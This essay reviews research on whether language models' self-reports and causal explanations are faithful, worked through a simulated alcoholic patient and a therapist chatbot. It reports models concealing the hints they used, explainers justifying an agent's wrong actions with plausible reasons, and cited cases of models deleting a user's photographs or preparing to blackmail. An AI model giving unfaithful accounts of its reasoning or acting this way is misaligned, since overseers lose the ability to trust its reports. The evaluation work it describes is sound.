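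The default "no" can also hide information present in the network. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing the activity that makes Gemma refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. The prompt matters too, but its effect is inconsistent. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a document about introspection cut Llama 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, whereas similar information greatly improved detection in Qwen-32B. A low success rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the information is missing, and we can't assume that a rate measured with one model or prompt holds for another.

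### Injected pain and ratings of mood

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, injected patterns for pain, sadness and fear into three open models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. The larger of two Qwen models did not name the pain in any of 2,880 trials. The smaller models' reports almost never revealed more than the altered text of their answers did.

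The pain pattern was still present in the activations and affected what the models did. Just before the report, a probe distinguished it from sadness with 98–100% accuracy. When the larger Qwen model had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80–83% of trials under the pain pattern and in 16–29% under sadness. If hopelessness worked like this in a simulated patient, it could change the patient's behaviour without appearing in the patient's account of that behaviour.

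Ferrara then kept injecting the pattern while the models answered. At about the strength used in earlier work, they named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At a higher strength, Llama named pain in 38% of its reports about itself and in 38% of its judgements of a neutral passage by somebody else, so the injection was affecting its answers generally, not just those about itself. The results were slightly better for sadness and fear. In 6 of 20 comparisons, models named these emotions more often in themselves than in the neutral passage, by 2 to 30 percentage points.

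An unaltered copy of the model, reading the answers written under the stronger injection as somebody else's text, recognised pain in 15–79% of them. For these models, at least, reading the transcript was more informative than asking the injected model.

Martorell and Bianchi tested self-reports given as scores. They had eight open models hold 100 conversations each, and after every turn asked the model to rate, for example, how happy it was from 0 to 9. They compared the ratings with probe measurements of the same state before and after the question. Where the ratings were significantly related to the state before the question, that state explained on average only 2% of the variation in them, compared with 13.6% for the state after it. Asking for a rating itself changed the state considerably, and so did asking about the length of the previous reply.

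When the researchers pushed the activations towards one end of a scale, the rating moved as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings were not arbitrary. But a rating was usually tied at least as closely to the probe for some other state as to the probe for its own state. In the drinker's case, a rating of 5 might therefore depend on the activations at the moment of scoring and still be a bad guide to whatever shaped the patient's previous reply.

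These models had at most 27 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and were rating themselves rather than a character. Larger ones did not track the earlier state any better. Martorell and Bianchi mention that Anthropic's own comparison for the much more capable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 found at most moderate correlations between the models' sentiment ratings and emotion probes, even when the probes were read after the question. In an experiment in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026), four models' ratings of their own distress shifted when only the wording of a tool's description changed. One of the four was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which plays the drinker.

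### Training models to describe themselves

Researchers can train models to detect and name injected concepts more reliably. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that adding one trained list of numbers to Gemma's computation raised correct detection and naming by 55 percentage points on concepts absent from the training, with no false alarms. It also cites work by Rivera and Africa, whose trained model detected 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of new concepts correctly. Small models can learn this too. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) gives the example of a model with 7 billion parameters that correctly reported an injected thought about a volcano, a concept absent from its training.

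Ferrara's models learned to report pain, sadness and fear on 100% of new tasks, even though the text was identical in every condition, so they couldn't infer the state from it. But when he trained them on some states and tested them on others, they named the new ones correctly in 0–6% of cases. They often answered that nothing had changed, or used the label of a similar state from the training. Rivera and Africa's result looks better partly because, as Ferrara notes, the skill carried over only to concepts with patterns similar to the trained ones. A model trained to report neglect and pressure might therefore describe an unfamiliar cause as one of those two with equal confidence.

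Lindsey discusses two other experiments in which researchers asked models to describe what training had changed in them. Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to give randomly generated weights to the features of a decision. The models could report those weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training improved the reports.

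Plunkett's result is the most encouraging for causal attribution, because a weight describes how much a feature contributes to a decision. A model trained to raise hopelessness mainly in response to neglect might be able to report that rule. But Singh and colleagues point out that such reports may come from stored knowledge about the model rather than from monitoring what it is doing at the time. The model could then report the rule correctly on a turn when something else had produced the 5.

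Models seem to have an advantage over outside observers in judging some facts about themselves but not others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence mixed. It cites Binder and colleagues, who found that a trained model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model that had learned from records of that behaviour. It also cites Song and colleagues, who found that models' judgements of grammar matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

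### From noticing a state to naming its cause

In an injection experiment, the model has to report that something is present and, at most, what it is, but the drinker's attribution has to name what caused a change. "The therapist ignored my struggle" is right only if the score would probably have been lower had the therapist acknowledged the struggle. The network never processed a message in which the therapist did so. Its activations might show that it represented the neglect and that this affected the score, but they need not contain any record of what the score would otherwise have been. An engineer can find out by sending that other message and comparing the scores, which requires no introspection.

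A model also could not learn through introspection how chance affected the score. The software makes the random draw outside the network, so even a model with perfect access to its activations could report only how likely a 5 was.

Playing a character probably makes a model's reports of its own state even less reliable. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested its questions in several formats. Gemma did best as the usual assistant, and somewhat worse, but still without false alarms, when the user and assistant labels were removed or swapped. When the exchange became a story, or a dialogue between characters called Alice and Bob, Gemma reported injections that had not happened. Lindsey leaves open how far models tie particular states to the assistant rather than to the user or anyone else in the text. A simulated patient is a named character in a story, so the drinker's attribution comes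 from the format in which Gemma's reports were least reliable.

A designer could let the drinker finish the turn and then ask the model, as the assistant, which part of the input raised the score. This would at least ask for the model's explanation instead of the character's. The model would still have to name a cause, and it could do so by rereading the conversation, as an outside reader would.

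## What makes a causal attribution true, and how to test it

An explanation can be true even if it is a guess. A lodger who blames the kettle for a blown fuse without checking the wiring is right if the kettle blew it. Likewise, "Therapist ignored my struggle" is true if that is what raised the drinker's hopelessness score, whether or not the model can introspect.

### Faithful, plausible, coherent and accurate

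Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's output. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. For example, a judge could sentence a defendant based on persuasive but false reasons for a program's prediction that the defendant will reoffend.

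People cannot establish that an explanation is faithful by judging its quality. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Nor would better decisions by users establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights would give no information about how the program reached its answers.

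Faithfulness also differs from coherence, which is how well an explanation fits everything else the agent writes. *Position: Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that simulated people can give fluent, coherent reasons without any traceable process of belief behind them. In the drinker's case, the model writes each step as a continuation of the last, so the steps would probably fit together no matter what had raised the score.

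Finally, an explanation can be accurate about the world and still be unfaithful. The transcript may show that the therapist ignored the drinker's struggle, even if this had no effect on the score. An explanation can also be faithful but inaccurate. Suppose the model misreads a kind remark as mockery, raises the score to 5 for that reason, and writes that the therapist mocked the patient. The explanation is wrong about the therapist but correctly identifies the reading that raised the score. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly point out that a model can faithfully explain a wrong answer.

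Jacovi and Goldberg's definition is hard to apply directly because nobody has an independent record of the model's reasoning to compare with the explanation. A practical substitute is to change the supposed cause and see whether the result changes.

### Rerunning the update without the named cause

Suppose the therapist's message, m, recommends abstinence and adds a dismissive sentence, "Plenty of people manage it." This sentence is the feature c that the attribution blames, and S is the new hopelessness score. The effect of c is

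E[S | m] − E[S | m with c replaced]

E is the average over many reruns, which are needed because the model's output is partly random. The engineer restores the program to its state when the message arrived and runs the update many times. They then do the same with another sentence in place of the dismissive one, and subtract the second average from the first.

The figures below are invented. Hopelessness is at 4 before the message, and in every rerun it either stays there or rises to 5.

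| Version | Reruns ending in a 5 | Average score | Effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 of 100 | 4.8 | | |
| Dismissive sentence replaced | 70 of 100 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Persona's belief that it is beyond help removed | 10 of 100 | 4.1 | 0.7 | 0.05 |

The standard error is the typical error that chance introduces into a difference. For the dismissive sentence it is √(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.7 × 0.3/100) ≈ 0.06, or about 6 percentage points in the share of 5s. The observed difference is 10 points, less than twice the standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The engineer would need about 300 reruns of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. The effect of the belief is 70 points, which is 14 times its standard error and too large to be due to chance.

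The attribution therefore names something with little or no effect and omits a much larger cause. An engineer who trusted it would make the chatbot less dismissive and find that the patient's hopelessness rose almost as often as before. In the worked example by Steenstra and colleagues, the appraisal does reflect the belief, so someone who read both the appraisal and the attribution would be more likely to notice the larger cause.

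The belief can be said to have caused the change even though the drinker held it all along. We blame a fire on the match, and not on the oxygen it also needed, because the fire would not have started without the match. The dismissive sentence in this example is not like the match, because the score usually rises without it.

These results describe a tendency and cannot establish what caused one particular 5. If the 10-point difference is accurate and the dismissive sentence never lowers the score, then 10 of the 80 fives, or 12.5%, would not have occurred without that sentence, but the log does not show whether the drinker's 5 is one of them.

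After changing the message, the engineer also has to rerun both the appraisal and the score. The appraisal comes before the score and may repeat what was dismissive about the message. If it does and the engineer keeps the old appraisal, the slight will still be in the prompt, and the sentence will appear to matter less than it does.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turn this kind of comparison into the rule that an explanation should mention a factor if and only if the factor changed the decision. The "only if" rules out explanations that also list factors that had no effect. An attribution that blamed the therapist, the belief, a brother and the weather might include every real cause, and would then pass a test that checked only for omissions.

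Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness instead of applying a yes-or-no rule, because every explanation simplifies and so will be wrong for some inputs. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) does this by estimating two quantities for each concept in a prompt: how much changing it alters the model's answers, and how often the model's explanations present it as an influence. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two, which is high if the explanations mostly mention the concepts with large effects and negative if they favour those with small ones.

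Matton and colleagues also compare the whole distribution of answers, which can reveal effects that don't show up in the average. If a blunt message raised hopelessness in half the reruns and lowered it by the same amount in the other half, the average would not change even though the message had an effect.

### When replacing one thing is not enough

Suppose the advice to abstain and the dismissive sentence would each have been enough to raise the score. If the engineer replaces either one, the other still raises the score, so neither seems to have any effect. The opposite happens with causes that work only together. If the advice raises the score only in a patient who believes that nothing can help, then removing either the advice or the belief prevents the rise, so each seems responsible for the whole rise.

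To tell these cases apart, the engineer can run all four combinations of two possible causes, A and B. If P is the percentage of reruns that end in a 5, the interaction between them is

P(both) − P(only A) − P(only B) + P(neither)

If each cause is sufficient alone, the invented figures might be 80 − 80 − 80 + 10 = −70. If the causes work only together, they might be 80 − 10 − 10 + 10 = 70. If the effects add up, the result is zero. An attribution that names only one of the causes is incomplete in all three cases. To prevent the effect, a chatbot has to avoid both causes if each is sufficient alone, but avoiding either one is enough if they work only together.

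*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) criticises most earlier tests for changing one concept at a time, which misses the effects of combinations. But testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten possible causes have 1,024 combinations, so rerunning each 100 times would take more than 100,000 runs to explain one score.

Harm that builds up slowly is harder to test. Steenstra and colleagues write that harm in therapy rarely comes from a single response and more often accumulates through patterns such as repeated invalidation. If the therapist has been slightly dismissive for ten turns, the tenth message may coincide with the rise from 4 to 5 but account for very little of it. The engineer could replace all ten messages and rerun the session, but the patient would reply differently and the two conversations would soon diverge. The engineer would have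 to compare many whole sessions with and without the dismissive messages. This would measure the effect of a dismissive manner, but it wouldn't show which message caused the harm.

An experiment in *Thought Branches* by Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) suggests how to trace the build-up. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose cases where the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint in its written reasoning. They then copied longer and longer portions of this reasoning into prompts without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations from each. The wrong answer usually became more common gradually, with no single sentence responsible. An engineer could similarly copy the first two, four or six turns of a dismissive session, continue each copy with a considerate therapist, and see how much of the damage remained.

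Some scores would rise whatever the therapist wrote, because of the persona's despair or the model's tendency to make a troubled character's story get worse. The log shows the scores before and after the message, but the message's effect is the difference between the score with it and the score without it. The engineer can measure how much the score rises anyway by replacing the whole message with something neutral, such as "Go on." If hopelessness still reaches 5 in 70 of 100 reruns, the therapist's message explains little of the rise.

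Drift can also hide harm. Suppose a considerate message would have brought hopelessness down from 4 to 3, but after the actual message it stays at 4. The therapist has left the patient worse off than a considerate message would have, but the score has not changed, so the model has no change to explain. Someone who read only the attributions could miss this harm.

### What to put in its place

The measured effect of a sentence depends on what replaces it. The engineer could delete "Plenty of people manage it", exchange it for a neutral remark, or replace it with "You've been fighting this for a long time." Only the last directly tests the claim that the therapist ignored the struggle, because it supplies the missing acknowledgment. But a warm sentence may lower hopelessness in any patient, including one who did not feel ignored. If only the warm version lowers the score, the engineer has learned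 that sympathy helps, but not that the dismissive sentence hurt.

Edits can also go wrong. Matton and colleagues used GPT-4o to make their edits, and most were good, but some changed too much, too little or the wrong thing. One deleted the mention of a growth on a scan from a medical question that then asked what kind of cell the growth came from. Another was meant to swap two people's races but also swapped their sexes. A third removed the word "man" but left "he". In the drinker's case, a careless edit might remove the dismissive sentence and also soften the advice, and the effect of softening the advice would then be wrongly attributed to the sentence.

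Sentences that researchers write themselves may have too little effect. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning of models that were about to blackmail someone. The handwritten sentences changed the outcome only slightly. Similar sentences that the model itself had produced at that point had larger and more consistent effects, apparently because the handwritten ones fitted badly with the surrounding reasoning and the model often ignored them.

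Here the therapist is a chatbot too, so an engineer could ask it for new replies until one acknowledged the struggle. That reply would be something the chatbot might really write, but it might also drop the advice to abstain. The engineer would then have to choose between using a realistic reply and editing the original so that only the acknowledgment changes.

All of this is harder because the attribution is vague. "Ignored my struggle" could refer to one sentence, the tone of the message or a question the therapist failed to ask. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos et al., 2026) avoids this problem by having the model make the edit. The model classifies a text, makes the smallest edit that it expects to change its classification, and then classifies the new version. An engineer could ask for the smallest change to the therapist's message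 that would have kept hopelessness at 4, then rerun the update with the edited message. This would turn the explanation into a testable prediction. It would still be wise to judge the edit only by whether it works, because when models in the study first identified the key reasons, their edits came closer to human reasoning but changed the classification less often.

### Backward and forward tests

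The tests above are backward tests, which start from the score and check whether the named cause produced it. A forward test edits the attribution and checks whether the edit changes what the agent does next. Cheah and colleagues call the property that backward tests measure explanatory faithfulness, and the one that forward tests measure causal faithfulness.

A forward test for the drinker would keep the conversation and the score of 5 but replace "Therapist ignored my struggle" with an alternative such as "Therapist is right, but I'm not ready." The engineer would then rerun the emotion regulation step and the reply. If the patient became more open, the attribution would be influencing the patient's behaviour.

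An attribution can pass either test and fail the other. If the dismissive sentence did raise the score, but the model would have written "Easier said than done" whatever the attribution, the explanation is correct but has no influence. If the persona's belief raised the score, but the model blames the therapist and so makes the patient withdraw, the explanation is false but changes the rest of the session.

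*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) shows how false reasoning can control an agent's actions. The agent had to archive files without touching any that were locked. Sometimes the program announced that a file's lock had been switched without stating whether the file was now locked, so the agent had to work this out from earlier events. The researchers then gave the agent reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different. The agent acted on this reasoning, even though the true history was still in its prompt. A simulated patient might likewise act on a grievance that the transcript contradicts.

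Explanations can also go out of date. In one test, Mouseli and Moayedi's agent correctly noted that a file was unlocked, but a later event locked it. Without new reasoning, the smaller of their two models wrongly moved the file in 31 of 75 cases when its old notes were in the prompt, and in 10 when they were not. If the drinker's program carries old attributions forward, "Therapist ignored my struggle" could keep affecting the patient after the therapist has apologised. The new appraisal on each turn may limit this, since fresh reasoning made the file agents respond more to recent events.

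A forward test is still needed after finding the relevant information inside the network, because the model may not act on that information. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent navigating a maze in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. When they copied in reasoning from another decision, the agent's next move followed it, but editing the activations gave them only limited control. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and chose to walk into it anyway. Similarly, the drinker's model could represent the therapist's neglect without using it to set the score.

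*Thought Branches* shows why a forward test that finds no effect can be misleading. When Macar and colleagues removed a sentence from a model's reasoning, the model often wrote the same idea again later, so they counted how many removals it took before the idea stayed away. If an engineer deletes the drinker's attribution, the model can rebuild the grievance from the conversation and write the same reply, so the deletion would appear to have no effect even if the reply depended on the grievance. *RFEval* (2026) is a benchmark of forward tests, which alter a model's stated reasoning and check whether its answer follows. High scores on such a benchmark would not show that the drinker is right about the therapist, because that takes a backward test.

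### Do these tests suit self-explanations?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests do not suit language models' explanations of themselves. They argue that none of the three assumptions Jacovi and Goldberg found behind earlier tests holds for language models.

One assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. But even one language model can vary its answers and explanations from run to run, so a single run can't give a firm verdict on an attribution. The best remedy is to run the model more often. Matton and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each version of a question and pooled information across questions to make their estimates steadier. Comparing a model with itself under two prompts also avoids any assumption about two models. But checking one possible cause on each turn of a 48-turn session, with 100 runs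 of each of two versions, would take 9,600 runs, so testers would probably check only a sample of turns.

Another assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can change a language model's answer, so a score might fall after an edit because of the new wording rather than the new meaning. An engineer can check this by rewording the dismissive sentence in several ways that keep it dismissive. If these rewordings also change the share of 5s by 10 points, a 10-point fall after the edit that changes the meaning is no evidence that the therapist's neglect caused the patient's hopelessness. If a comma does raise the patient's hopelessness, the comma is a cause, and an attribution that blames the therapist's neglect is wrong.

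Herrewijnen and colleagues add that asking a model to explain itself can change its answers. The request for an attribution is therefore part of the system under test, and the engineer should keep it in every rerun.

The remaining assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Many tests that remove words and check whether the answer changes rely on it. However, a language model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. For example, it may still judge a review to be positive or negative after every word that expresses a feeling has been removed. Herrewijnen and colleagues largely answer this objection themselves, arguing that if an explanation credits certain words and the answer stays the same without them, that is evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. This is slightly too strong, because the answer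 would also stay the same if another sufficient cause were present. The engineer can check for that by removing both causes, which also avoids assuming that causes act independently.

They also object that altered texts can be unnatural, which may make a model refuse to answer, and that synthetic texts may contain hidden patterns the model can exploit. Mayne and colleagues address such problems by taking their comparisons from real data. To test an explanation of a heart disease prediction, for instance, they find other patients in the dataset who differ in at most two recorded features. The audit's sessions contain thousands of therapist messages that could serve the same purpose, but real messages usually differ in many ways at once, which would make it harder to tell which difference mattered.

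Mayne and colleagues also define faithfulness differently. For them, a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. Other models make the predictions, with and without the explanation, and the score is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose an observer predicts whether other messages will raise the drinker's hopelessness, and is right 60% of the time before reading the attribution and 70% of the time after. The score is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, a quarter of the possible improvement. All 18 models that Mayne and colleagues tested had positive scores. This is the strongest evidence that self-explanations are informative, and the test doesn't require isolating a single cause.

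But an explanation can help with prediction without naming the cause. Suppose dismissive messages usually also demand abstinence, and only the demand affects the hopelessness score. "Therapist ignored my struggle" would then help an observer predict when hopelessness will rise, but an engineer who made the chatbot kinder and kept the demand would see no improvement. The engineer still needs the backward test, because she is reading the attribution to decide what to change.

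Parcalabescu and Frank, whom Cheah and colleagues cite, argue more generally that many tests of faithfulness measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works inside. This is true of any test that changes only the text of a prompt, because it doesn't examine the activations. But someone repairing the chatbot mainly needs to know whether a different message would have led to a different score.

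Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge explanations by how much they help people make decisions. But they also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still requires testing for faithfulness first.

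## What tests of models' self-explanations have found

Nobody appears to have run these tests on a simulated patient's attributions, but researchers have run similar ones on other self-explanations. The closest is Szeider's experiment, in which models' distress ratings shifted with the wording of a tool's description. His models rated a changing state repeatedly as they worked, as the drinker's model does. He applied the standard of semantic invariance, which holds that a faithful report should stay the same when the wording around the model changes but its situation does not.

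### A tool that does nothing

Szeider had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 submit data to a program that rejected every submission, giving a new reason each time. He made the task impossible because real progress would have given the models a good reason to report less distress. With every action, each model described its state in a few words and rated its distress from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

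In the main condition, the model could also use a second tool, described as a way to reset its internal state if it noticed strain. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. In the control condition, the second tool reported that the system was running normally. Three more conditions varied the wording. Each model did ten runs in each condition, 200 runs in all, and every run failed.

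On their next action after using the reset tool, models rated their distress an average of 1.17 points lower. Gemini's rating fell by 1.52. In one case, Gemini went from "stuck", with a rating of 6, to "ready to continue", with a rating of 4. GPT-5.1's rating fell by only 0.38, perhaps because it was already close to 2 and had little room to fall. The neutral tool made no difference to Claude's ratings and almost none to GPT-5.1's (0.08), though Gemini's fell by 0.30 and Grok's by 0.57.

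The models chose when to use the tools, which complicates the comparison. The reset tool's description recommended it for moments of strain, and the neutral tool's did not, so models may have used the reset tool when their ratings were at a peak and about to fall anyway. Comparing ratings over the whole session avoids this problem. Between the first ten actions and the period after the fortieth, Grok's average distress rose by 2.78 points with the neutral tool and 1.26 with the reset tool. For Gemini, which plays the drinker, the difference was much smaller (0.75 against 0.62).

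Szeider then tested the tool's description and the message it returned separately. A soothing description with a plainer message lowered the ratings by 1.29 points on average, about as much as when both were soothing. For Gemini, a soothing message with a plainer description lowered them just as much. The separation was imperfect, because even the plainer description offered "a fresh start".

In the last condition, he told the models to rate only whether their submissions were succeeding and to treat any talk of strain or balance as cosmetic. Grok's ratings still fell by 1.12 points after a reset. Gemini's fell by 2.41, or by 1.71 if every use of the tool counts equally, so the instruction did not help. Claude stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable estimate. An engineer therefore can't assume that telling Gemini in the prompt to ignore irrelevant wording would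 work.

The words the models used to describe their state hardly changed. Szeider classed 34.5% of them as positive before a reset and 39.4% after, a difference that could be due to chance. Each model gave its numbers and its words in the same action, but a reader who saw only the words would have missed most of the effect.

The ratings could still have been true. Szeider compares the reset tool to a sugar pill. A patient who takes one and reports less pain may really be in less pain, and the tool's description may similarly have changed something inside the network, which the rating then reflected correctly. Szeider could not check this because he had no access to the activations. In either case, the ratings were a poor indicator of how the task was going.

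The sugar pill is an even better comparison for a simulated patient, because a therapist's words are supposed to affect hopelessness. A real drinker might feel more hopeful after hearing that a breathing exercise restores balance, so it would be realistic for a simulated drinker to do the same. Semantic invariance is a fair standard only for text that no patient could react to. Suppose an engineer renamed the program's scoring step "recovery check" and hopelessness fell. The patient cannot see that name, so an attribution that credited the therapist would be false. But passing such a test would not prove much, because a model that gave every patient a score of 4 would also pass.

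### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Szeider's models reported what state they were in, whereas the drinker gave a cause for a change of state. Research on chain-of-thought reasoning comes closer to testing that kind of explanation. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a cue planted in the prompt could sway a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning, and Lanham and colleagues measured how much the answer depended on that reasoning.

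Newer models trained specifically to reason still leave things out of their stated reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which such models typically revealed using a hint in only 1–20% of cases. It also cites a 2026 study in which Young tested 12 open-weight models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters and found their reasoning faithful in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. These ranges come from different models and tests, so neither provides a rate for Gemini. Szeider cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues showing that unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted a cue.

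For the drinker, the persona's belief that nothing can help could act like a hint. It is in the prompt and may raise the score, but the attribution doesn't mention it. Hint experiments are good at catching such omissions, but they don't test whether the reasons the model does give had any effect.

Training may make the problem worse. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports that in one experiment, reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without changing accuracy. The training rewarded only correct answers, so a model that used a hint to reach the right answer and then wrote a plausible argument for it would still earn the full reward. Other training could reward better explanations. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) scores explanations by whether another model can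 use them to predict answers to altered questions.

Some of these results also cast doubt on the drinker's appraisal, which the model writes before the score. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites evidence that models can settle on an answer before they start writing their reasoning. It also cites an experiment in which the written steps stopped influencing the answer 70–85% of the way through. The appraisal could therefore be a justification for a score of 5 that was already very likely when the model started writing.

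Gemini's hidden working might be more informative than anything in the log. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the thinking that open-weight reasoning models do before answering diverges in faithfulness from their answers. If Gemini attributed the 5 to the persona in its working but blamed the therapist in its official attribution, a clinician reading the log would see only the official attribution.

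### When the explanation is an edit

Models look better when they can explain an answer by editing the text that led to it, as in the experiment by Kalyvas and colleagues. Ten models classified film reviews as positive or negative, or judged whether one sentence followed from another. An explanation counted as faithful if the model's edit changed its answer.

Larger models were much better at this. The correlation between model size and success rate was 0.87, and each doubling in size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points. Larger models also concentrated their edits more on the words that people had marked as evidence for the answer. The trend cannot continue for long, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. The models ranged from about 1 billion to just over 70 billion parameters, which is about six doublings, and six rises of 12 points already add up to 72 points.

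This does not necessarily conflict with Young's finding that training predicts faithfulness better than size does. Kalyvas and colleagues compared models within two families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, whose members have similar training, so size was the main thing that varied. The two studies also used different tests, and a model can learn which edits would change its answer and still fail to mention a hint it has used.

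Success might not require self-knowledge either. Any competent reader knows that replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" will turn a positive review into a negative one, and most classifiers would label it that way. A larger model may just be better at reading and editing. Researchers could test this by having a second model of the same size write the edits. If those edits changed the first model's answers just as often, the first model would have no special insight into itself. An engineer might not care, because an edit that reliably keeps the drinker's hopelessness at 4 is useful whichever model wrote it.

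The version that asked for key reasons first produced edits that looked more human but worked less often, which should worry anyone who judges explanations by how sensible they look. Kalyvas and colleagues suggest that the reasons reflected the prompt's structure rather than what had driven the decision. In 12 of 20 comparisons, the most faithful version was one that kept the original answer and the request for an edit in the same conversation.

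The audit's prompt also imposes a structure taken from psychological theory, which may make the drinker more believable without making the attribution more faithful. The comparison is loose, because the experiment's tasks had short texts and two possible answers, while the drinker's model updates ten scores after a conversation of possibly dozens of turns. Both model families tested also date from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is more capable than any of those models.

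### Explaining another agent's actions

If a model explains its own decisions poorly, a developer might have a different model explain them. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, tested this arrangement on an agent that tracks electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation to match. The agent, which is not a language model, keeps a numerical estimate of demand, so the researchers could read the estimate directly and compare it with actual demand. At each hourly step, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or a version of Gemini wrote a one-sentence explanation of the agent's action for a human operator.

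The researchers added 600 megawatts to each of ten consecutive demand readings, as a faulty or hacked meter might. The agent's estimate drifted by up to 490 megawatts, about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. None of the 30 explanations from those ten steps mentioned anything unusual. At the last step, actual demand was 52,180 megawatts, below the forecast of 52,300. GPT-4o's explanation was that the agent had increased generation because demand was slightly above the forecast, and it called this "a routine response".

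GPT-4o's explanation was faithful, because the agent did increase generation in response to the high reading, but it was useless to an operator who needed to know that the reading was wrong. A patient simulator's explanations could have a similar fault. If a bug fed the drinker's model an old message instead of the therapist's latest one, an attribution could correctly identify the old message as the cause without showing that the program had malfunctioned.

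The explainers might have noticed a larger error. Raval and colleagues tried only one size, which was not much larger than the agent's usual error of about 403 megawatts. The explainers saw one step at a time, so they could not notice ten high readings in a row. They were also prompted to concentrate on practical implications, "not the math". The researchers have not checked whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught the problem, and if it would not, the explainers can hardly be blamed for missing it.

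In a second test, each explainer received 20 cases in which the agent had moved generation the wrong way. GPT-4o and Claude each justified the action in 16 cases, and Gemini did so in 19. They typically said it saved money, smoothed out demand or followed the forecast. The figures they cited were correct, which would have made the justifications harder for an operator to doubt.

These percentages are rough, because with 20 cases an 80% result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 58% to 92%. All the cases came from about eight days of data, and the researchers have no record of how they selected them. They counted an action as wrong if demand then moved in the opposite direction and the agent's own planner had rated an opposite action as better, a definition they settled on only after the experiment. The explainers could not see the next hour's demand, so some of the "wrong" actions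 may have looked reasonable at the time. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus also date from 2024.

For anyone who runs a patient simulator, the most useful part of the study is probably the wording of the request. The prompt asked why the agent had chosen the action, which implies that it had a good reason, so Raval and colleagues treat their rates as upper bounds. They have not tried a neutral question. The audit asks the drinker's model why its state changed, which likewise implies that something in the session changed it. An engineer could instead ask whether the therapist's message had made any difference and allow "no clear cause" as an answer. If the model never chose that answer, even after messages that reruns had shown to have no effect, the engineer would have very little reason to trust its attributions.

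### Agents in character

The models in these experiments explained themselves or another program, but the drinker's model speaks as somebody else. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a model's beliefs about the people it plays match how it then plays them. It used the Trust Game, in which a player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a stranger. The amount sent is tripled, and the stranger decides how much to send back.

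The researchers first asked a model how a trait such as age or openness to new experiences affects the amount people send. Then the model played 50 personas with different traits, and the researchers compared its prediction with the results using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model put the groups in the right order, 0 if its order was unrelated to the results, and −1 if its order was reversed.

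The median correlation across nine traits ranged from 0.00 to 0.83, depending on the model and the question. All three models correctly predicted the effect of openness every time. For level of education, every correlation was negative. Some of these figures are less precise than they look, because a trait with only two groups, such as US citizenship, can only have a correlation of 1 or −1.

Asking for amounts in dollars also showed that the models greatly exaggerated how much the traits mattered. Their estimates of openness's share of the variation in giving were off by more than 50 percentage points. An attribution could likewise name a real cause but make a small contribution sound like the full explanation. "Therapist ignored my struggle" doesn't indicate how large the effect was, and most readers would assume it was large.

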